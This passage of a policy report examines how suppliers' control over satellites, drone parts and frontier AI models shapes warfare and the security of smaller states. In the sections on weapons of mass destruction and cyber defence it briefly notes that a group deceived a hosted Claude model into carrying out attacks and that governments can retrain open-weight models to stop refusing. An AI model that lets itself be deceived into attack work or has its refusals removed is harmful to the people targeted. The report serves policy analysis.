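Hezbollah, which uses Iranian designs, controls drones by an even simpler method, through fibre-optic cables. These drones killed three Israeli soldiers and a civilian in about a month of the group's current war with Israel.

### Turkey and its customers

For years the United States refused to sell armed drones to most countries that wanted them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia bought Chinese ones. Turkey developed its own, and the Turkish manufacturer Baykar says it has signed contracts to export the Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries.

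Azerbaijan used TB2s, along with Israeli loitering munitions, to destroy Armenian air defences and tanks in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Ethiopia's government flew Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones against Tigrayan forces, and a strike on a camp for displaced people in January 2022 killed more than 50. Burkina Faso uses TB2s against insurgents, and three of its drone strikes in 2023 killed at least 60 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. Kyrgyzstan used the TB2 in border fighting with Tajikistan in 2022.

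These governments gained the ability to watch and bomb from the air without training fighter pilots or buying expensive aircraft. AI provided little of this uplift. A TB2 drone can take off, follow a route and land by itself, but a crew on the ground chooses the target and releases the weapon. Turkish companies advertise much more autonomy in newer products, but there is little public evidence of how well it works in combat.

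The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon killed people also involves a Turkish product. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had pursued retreating convoys a year earlier with drones and loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2 from the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news reports called the episode the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

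The panel established that Kargu-2s were in Libya, in breach of the UN arms embargo, but not that one had chosen its own target in combat or killed anybody. STM's chief executive said that the drone can't attack until an operator presses a button. Wreckage can't show whether a drone chose its own target, because an operator can also fly the same drone by hand.

### Cutting off a military user

Satellite links give an outside supplier the most immediate control over a drone. SpaceX has never officially sold its Starlink satellite internet service in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries and front men (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In late 2025 the troops began attaching the terminals to drones, including the Molniya, a cheap model made partly of plywood and foam. The Molniya has an average range of 30 kilometres, but with Starlink it could hit vehicles up to 100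 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

SpaceX blocked Russian users from Starlink on 1 February 2026, and Ukraine drew up a whitelist of terminals allowed to work. Three weeks later, the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already weakening Russia's longer-range attacks on supply lines but was unlikely to stop the campaign. Russia turned to mesh networks, in which each device passes the signal to the next, and to mothership drones, which carry smaller drones closer to their targets. A Ukrainian commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX's Starlink block is already disrupting Russia's elite drone unit*.

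Ten months after the block, Russia was hitting Kyiv with self-guiding drones. The block may have sped this up, but Russia had been working on the technology since 2023.

Ukraine's interceptor drones rely on Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which Ukraine gets through an agreement with the US government. In October 2026 the terminals stopped working on fast-moving drones, and then worked only up to 160 km/h. Two American officials and a Western one said the order to limit the service came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report. A senior American official denied that the president had made such a request. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

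Starshield service in Ukraine returned by 24 October (Hallas, 2026, *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions*), but problems began again in November. A Ukrainian official told Ravid (2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*) that the restrictions affected 10% of missions on the first day, 50% on the second and all of them on the third. SpaceX denied any change (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Russia's newest jet-powered drones can reach 600 km/h, and *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) cites the Ukrainian prime minister's estimate that Russia would launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month.

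Ukraine still has other defences. On 6 December its commander-in-chief said it was shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). It is unclear whether the speed limit still applied by then. At 6,500 launches a month, the remaining 20% would be 1,300 drones.

Washington can therefore weaken a drone force as abruptly as it shut off Anthropic's models in June. But onboard AI is an obvious way around this control, because an interceptor that can steer itself at the end of its flight no longer needs a full-speed link. Every cut-off gives armies another reason to build weapons that work without an operator, which the supplier probably doesn't want.

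Cloud companies have similar power over military headquarters. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the story and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in September, but continued its other work for the Israeli military. According to The Guardian's sources, the unit had already moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. One company's refusal does not achieve much when a competitor sells the same service, and no government ordered the other companies to refuse too.

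Drone parts come mainly from China. Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers both depend on Chinese chips, motors, magnets and batteries, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe Chinese export restrictions as a warning to both. Beijing could probably slow drone production in either country far more by restricting these parts than by closing Alibaba's models. But many of the parts are civilian goods that middlemen can buy anywhere. After more than four years of wartime sanctions, Ukrainian military intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in one of Russia's newest jet drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

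Canada tried to withhold a more specialised part. In October 2020 it suspended exports of the TB2's camera system because Azerbaijan was using the drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, and it cancelled the permits in April 2021. Baykar switched to a Turkish camera and kept exporting the drones.

Satellites are much harder to replace than cameras. Ukraine had as many as 200,000 Starlink terminals in October 2025. OneWeb, the main European alternative, expected to supply 5,000 to 10,000 terminals, which are bulkier and can't yet carry all the video that drone teams need. Ukraine raised the share of domestically made weapons at the front from 10% in 2022 to 40% in late 2024. Producers' decisions shape drone warfare mostly through satellites and parts. Decisions about frontier models have had little effect on it so far.

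### What arms-export rules cover

The main international rules on drone exports are based on range and payload, and take little account of a drone's AI capability. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, are supposed to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A TB2 carries about 150 kilograms and an ordinary Shahed has a warhead of about 50, so both are well below the payload threshold. The rules are looser for lighter systems with a long range, and each government decides on those exports case by case. Turkey and the United States are members, while China and Iran are not.

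Another voluntary agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lists military goods and civilian goods with military uses. The list includes software specially designed for weapons, so a finished target-recognition network for an armed drone would probably need an export licence. A general vision model that an army downloads would not, and neither would a hobbyist computer. The army can then do the most important step, training the model on its own footage to recognise targets, entirely inside its own country.

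The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its parties to consider whether the weapons they export could be used for serious violations of humanitarian law. China joined in 2020, but the United States, Turkey, Israel and Iran are not parties. The Turkish government therefore decides for itself whether Ethiopia or Burkina Faso gets more TB2s. The UN embargo on Libya binds every country, but the Kargu-2 still got there.

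### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

These weapons could kill far more people than drones, and AI's contribution to them is much harder to observe. The most systematic public study is *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, funded by an agency of the US Defense Department. Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists, many of whom advise governments, about how AI could affect each stage of a weapons programme over the next five to ten years.

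| Stage | Where AI could save work | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Searching the literature, running simulations | Experiments that check the results |
| Acquisition | Organising purchases | Controlled materials and equipment |
| Production | Running a plant more efficiently | The plant and its skilled operators |
| Making a usable weapon | Some design work | Testing and practical experience |
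| Delivery | Planning and guidance | A working missile, aircraft or drone |

A programme has to get through all five stages, so help with the first may not bring a weapon much closer. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI is changing weapons development gradually and has not removed the main barriers.

The barriers are highest for nuclear weapons. A state needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants, a lot of money and years of work. AI can improve simulations and maintenance, but it can't produce the material. Nuclear plants are also easier to find than software. American and Israeli aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran in 2026, but bombing could not destroy every copy of a downloaded model.

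Chemical weapons programmes need new ideas less than they need raw materials, industrial equipment and people who can handle poisons safely, because governments already know how to make effective agents. AI has more to work with in biology, since much of the research is already digital and medicine and agriculture use the same tools. But living organisms are unpredictable, and making a weapon from them takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

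Bajema and Zarka also distinguish between raising novices' abilities and improving experts'. They expect states with strong scientific programmes and their own secret data to gain the most, because a model's usefulness depends on its training data and very little data on weapons is public. North Korea would therefore gain more than Ghana, even if both used the same model. Ghana also has no apparent wish for such weapons. Bajema and Zarka criticise other risk assessments for neglecting intent, and point out that the same actor has rarely had both the ability and the wish to build such weapons.

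The study is limited because it collects opinions and doesn't measure anything. It also dates from September 2025, and its warnings about unreliable chatbots are now much more outdated than its point about uranium. Bajema and Zarka say the situation could change quickly if AI learns to do physical work through robots or to advance science on its own.

Experiments with novices give some support to their caution. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, twice the score of expert virologists. That summer the research group Active Site tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. It gave 153 novices virology-related laboratory tasks and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of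 the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did do better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been slightly harmful or very useful. The models tested are also more than a year old now. Novices are a poor stand-in for the staff of a government laboratory, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and might get more out of a model's advice.

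The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. For nuclear weapons, inspections and export controls on materials matter far more than these safeguards. A model's refusals matter more in biology, because ordinary laboratories own much of the relevant equipment and controls on goods are less effective. But a government that downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

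## Whether withholding AI from smaller states makes anyone safer

Producers can delay other countries' access to a capability, but only until an open model has it. Supporters and critics of withholding largely agree on this, but they disagree about what happens during the delay and whether it holds back attackers more than defenders.

### The case for withholding

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a non-proliferation policy for AI. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* rejects the policy but accepts most of the reasoning behind it. The argument is that AI is improving quickly at programming and science, and at some point will make it much easier to hack a power grid or release an engineered virus. There are enough terrorist groups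 that somebody will try. Nobody can reliably prevent such attacks today, and a single one could kill thousands or even millions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that governments should keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models people can use.

Waiting also leaves more options open. A company that holds a model back can release it later if the fears prove exaggerated, but it can't take back weights it has published. This is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is huge and nobody knows how likely it is.

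This argument is mainly about terrorists. Governments are easier to deter because other countries can retaliate against them, but retaliation requires knowing who attacked. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI to make attackers harder to identify. Investigators identify hackers partly by their habits, such as reused malware and regular working hours, and an AI agent can write new malware and work all night. Google did not name a group or state behind the automated attack it reported in November 2026. So the case for withholding AI also extends to some smaller states, at least for cyberattacks.

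Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests enforcing such a policy by letting countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would be easier than nuclear control in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' export list has between 6 and 59. But the plan is meant to control the training of frontier models, and an attacker only needs to run one.

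### What a delay can buy

Toner doubts that any such policy could last, because a given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Similarly, if building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, inspectors would start by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would rather use the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first frontier model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one. During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they could help power and water companies repair their systems, get frontier models built into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Toner supports short delays that lengthen the buffer and tests that reveal dangerous abilities earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues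 had already argued for more adaptation of this kind in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), because restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it.

An invented example shows who gains from a delay. Suppose that a frontier model gets much better at finding software flaws, that open models match it seven months later, and that attackers have to wait for the open models. One defender needs four months to repair its systems with the new tool and 12 without it. Another has fewer skilled staff and needs ten months with the tool and 15 without. A defender that has to wait L months for the tool starts at the slower pace and finishes at the faster one. If the whole job takes n months without the tool and r months with it, the time left when the open model arrives is

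(1 − L ÷ n) × r

For the first defender, this is (1 − 7 ÷ 12) × 4, or about 1.7 months. The table shows how many months each defender is exposed to attackers with the new ability.

| Invented defender | Everyone gets the tool at once | Defender gets it seven months early | Defender waits, then uses the open model | Defender never gets to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months with the tool, 12 without | 4 | 0 | 1.7 | 5 |
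| 10 months with the tool, 15 without | 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 8 |

A delay is better than giving everyone the tool at once, except for the first defender if it never gets the tool, because that defender could have made the best use of it. Getting the tool early is always better than waiting for it. The example therefore supports staged access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, much more than it supports withholding a model from whole countries.

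It also covers only one new ability. If another arrived every six months, the second defender would still be dealing with the previous one when the next appeared. Toner accepts that adaptation might not be enough if AI advanced so fast that several threats came at once.

### When both sides have the same tool

*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) disputes the common view that attackers have a natural advantage in cyberspace because they need only one way in, while defenders must guard them all. It draws on a study of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Stuxnet probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran, and it was not very effective. A Belfer Center policy brief on the study attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly to their simple goals and their victims' poor management. If that's right, the same AI tool could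 favour the attacker or the defender, depending on how well the target is run.

*Deception and Detection*, published in *International Security*, argues that AI helps defence more than attack because attacks depend on creative deception. The simulated attacks that Claude Mythos Preview completed in 2026 don't refute this, because nobody was defending the networks and the model therefore had nobody to deceive.

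Murphy and Stone describe an earlier result by the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d. The chance that the attacker has at least one flaw the defender has missed is

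1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ᴺ

With ten flaws and invented probabilities, this gives:

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Chance of a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | almost 100% |

Better tools for both sides make the system less safe at first and much safer later. Supporters of withholding can cite the rise from 61% to 94%, and supporters of wide access can cite the 9%. Nobody knows where most real systems are on this path. The model may overstate the danger, because it assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender.

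But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and many are slow to do so. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In March 2017, the American credit agency Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw and fixed most of its systems within days, but it overlooked one old application. An audit had recommended automatic patching years earlier. Attackers got in that May, went unnoticed for 76 days and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax already knew about the flaw, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have prevented the breach.

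### When defenders have to wait and attackers don't

In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the government had to shut down its tax and customs systems. In May the new president declared a national emergency, and at the end of that month a second gang attacked the public health service. There is no sign that AI played a part, so the case isn't evidence of how much AI helps attackers. But it does show that a small state can be badly exposed to cyberattacks without making enemies of powerful states.

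Woodward and Rogoyski apply Murphy and Stone's argument about poorly resourced organisations to countries. They worry that a state can lose access to frontier models for defence while its attackers use nearly equivalent ones. In the invented example, the attacker might have the new ability from the start, perhaps by deceiving a hosted model, as the Chinese group GTG-1002 did with Claude in 2025. The better-staffed defender is then exposed for four months if it has the tool and for 8.7 months if it has to wait seven months for it. The same wait raises the other defender's exposure from 10 months to 12.3. Withholding therefore helps only if it slows attackers down, and it does harm if it slows defenders down more.

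Safeguards can have the same effect. Defenders test their systems by attacking them, so a filter that blocks attackers will also block some defenders' requests. Matthew Ferren, a former US Defense Department cyber official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that critics complained about this when Claude Fable 5 came out. Attackers can avoid such filters by running a downloaded model.

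But Woodward and Rogoyski's concern applies less to states that can run open models themselves. Their defenders can download any model a North Korean hacker can, and they know their own networks better. The concern applies more to a country like Costa Rica if it has neither the chips nor the staff to run these models, though such a country would also have trouble using Mythos.

Some benefits of frontier models reach every country, including those without access to the models. In July 2025 an AI agent at Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a free database program used in phones and browsers around the world. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. Computers in Ghana became safer if their owners installed the update, even though the government had no access to the AI. A ministry's custom-built tax software would not benefit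 in this way, because no American AI company will check it.

### Producers' control as a danger in itself

A producer with the best tool for finding software flaws can fix them or exploit them. The US National Security Agency knew about the flaw behind WannaCry for years and warned Microsoft only after the information had leaked. In 2026 the agency was reportedly using Mythos in cyber operations while most other governments had no access to it. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that a few American firms had a two-month head start with Mythos and that future models could bring similar delays for everyone else. A foreign government may see this kind of non-proliferation as a monopoly on a weapon.

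Companies have some of this power too. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can regulate them. Foreign governments have no vote in the laboratories' decisions and usually no contract that covers those decisions.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who think of AI as a "normal" technology, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that export controls now gain a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open models, license new releases and perhaps limit where researchers may work. They also argue that relying on one barrier leaves everyone unprepared if it fails, for example because someone finds a much cheaper way to train models.

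Advocates of resilience want better defences throughout society, and they accept short delays that give defenders time. They admit that governments have been bad at building these defences, because the work takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while a restriction needs only an order. This is a serious weakness in their position, because a few months' delay may be the only thing a government can deliver on time.

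### Whether control lasts

Supporters and critics of withholding AI both cite precedents. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The version of the Netscape web browser sold abroad used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997, a graduate student using about 250 ordinary workstations found a key of that length in three and a half hours. Strong encryption spread anyway, and protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. By 2000, after court rulings and industry pressure, the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

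The weakened encryption lasted much longer. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use keys that companies had shortened to meet the old export rules. The affected websites included the National Security Agency's own. The controls had failed to keep strong encryption from other countries and had left Americans less safe.

Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to encryption, but a single model can take up 1.4 terabytes, and the hardware needed to run it slows its spread. A hosted model is more like GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, but the service didn't start until December 2016. American control over satellite navigation therefore lasted for many years, even though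 rich allies were determined to build an alternative.

Europeans still use GPS, and most new phones now use it alongside Galileo. Europe spent heavily on Galileo as a fallback in case it was cut off from GPS, which had never happened. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country which controls something everybody needs will drive even its allies to duplicate it, because they can never fully trust its assurances. Duplicating AI would be harder, since a navigation satellite stays useful for over a decade and an AI model can fall behind in months.

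Restricting access to AI can fail in the long run and still do harm in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski make this point against people who dismiss export controls as futile. A state that loses access to frontier models for a year is harmed even if the policy eventually collapses.

### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. Nine days earlier, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) had warned that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American firms for their cybersecurity. After the cut-off, French President Emmanuel Macron said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly told other G7 leaders that the cut-off showed the danger of relying on American AI.

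Ferren criticised the order from the American side. The White House had wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before China had a model like Mythos, and in his view the order wasted some of that time. He wants as many defenders as possible to have such tools, even if some attackers get them too. Researchers at ORF Middle East note that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business uses and much cheaper, and advise middle powers to make sure they can stop using any supplier.

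In July the dispute spread to open models, after reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese ones. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the original version, and both were arguing the opposite to officials that week. All of these companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, so their positions are weak evidence about security.

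It is hard to tell how much the cut-off has changed what governments do. South Korea is starting a frontier programme, but officials there cite the rapid progress of American models rather than fear of losing access to them. Governments may also complain about dependence without acting to end it, since ending it is much harder.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

The right remedy depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy (2026), sets out four scenarios. They differ in how fast the frontier advances and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives.

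In Carnegie's Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group has systems that others can't copy, developers have learned to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and a strong motive to restrict access to the best models. The names of Carnegie's other scenarios suggest that Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large premium, Transform or Die combines fast progress with a small premium, and Adopt for Advantage combines slow progress with a small premium.

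The premium also depends on the task. It is already small for translating documents, but it was still large for breaking into a company's network when British and American testers compared models in July 2026. The same country could therefore be in Chokepoint World when it defends its power grid and in Transform or Die when it runs its tax office.

A small premium doesn't guarantee independence either. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts possible AI markets by whether models become interchangeable and by how much capital it takes to compete. In the "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are interchangeable, but only giant companies can afford to produce them. A small state could then switch suppliers easily, but all the suppliers might answer to the same two governments.

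### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What the state needs | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Something the producer wants | Sudden cut-offs | Producer's government can override it |
| Staged access for defenders | A trusted security team | Repairs before attackers catch up | Small countries rarely qualify |
| Open-weight back-up | Stored weights, chips, engineers | Loss of hosted models | Gets old within months |
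| Regional pooling | Willing partners | Costs too high for one country | Partners can fall out |
| Supply-chain bargaining | A product that producers can't replace | Long-term denial | Few countries have one |

Guaranteed access would work like an agreement on energy supplies. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation when access fails. The research group Forethought suggests that a country could get such promises by hosting an AI company's data centres, using its models so widely that cutting the country off would be costly, or buying shares in the company. These options would suit a rich country such as the United Arab Emirates better than Ghana. But even a rich country would be relying on the company to resist its home government, and in June Anthropic couldn't keep the models running even for Americans.

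A state can also side with one producer. Chatham House considers this the most rational choice for some countries with urgent security threats or little technical capacity, but warns that the junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. Smaller states may get better terms now than later. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the American lead gives Washington a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads, so it has a reason to make offers soon.

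Staged access does the most to ensure that defenders benefit from a delay before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski would give priority to allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders, and keep their access open even when a government restricts everyone else's. But adding users increases the risk of leaks, and Ferren writes that reports of unauthorised access to restricted models were one reason for the June order. Small populations are another obstacle to access. Anthropic chose most of its newer Glasswing partners because their systems affect over 100 million people, and Costa Rica has about five million. A regional security agency could qualify on behalf of several small countries, as ENISA might for Estonia.

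An open-weight back-up is the only one of the five that a state can arrange mostly by itself. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights on domestic computers, with enough chips to run them, and regularly practising the switch from a hosted model. They estimate the computing infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. With such a back-up, a ministry would have been able to keep working during the 19 days without Fable 5, though with a weaker model for the hardest security work.

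Proposals for pooling vary widely in ambition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep real technological choice by working together, though none of them can match the producers alone. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment goes further. In a podcast that Reed summarises, he proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, roughly 140 times the budget of South Korea's new frontier programme. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) instead urges middle powers to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies, which is much cheaper but assumes that they can get it. Chatham House suggests more modest cooperation, with shared warnings, joint response teams and emergency contacts between governments.

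Partners can also exclude each other. Britain helped pay for Galileo, but after it voted to leave the EU, the other members excluded it from work on the secure signal for governments. In 2018 Britain decided not to use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure. A small state that joins a European or Gulf AI project would depend on its partners instead of the United States, though perhaps on better terms.

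Winter-Levy and colleagues find supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have this leverage. But it works slowly, whereas Washington cut off Fable and Mythos in an evening, and a country that stopped its exports would also hurt its own companies. Estonia and Costa Rica would have to rely on allies that have such leverage.

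Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money should put basic security first, because a pound spent on it "almost certainly buys more protection today" than a pound spent on training a model. After the 2022 attacks, the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its cyberdefences. That would pay for only a small part of a frontier model, but it could pay for many security updates and people to install them.
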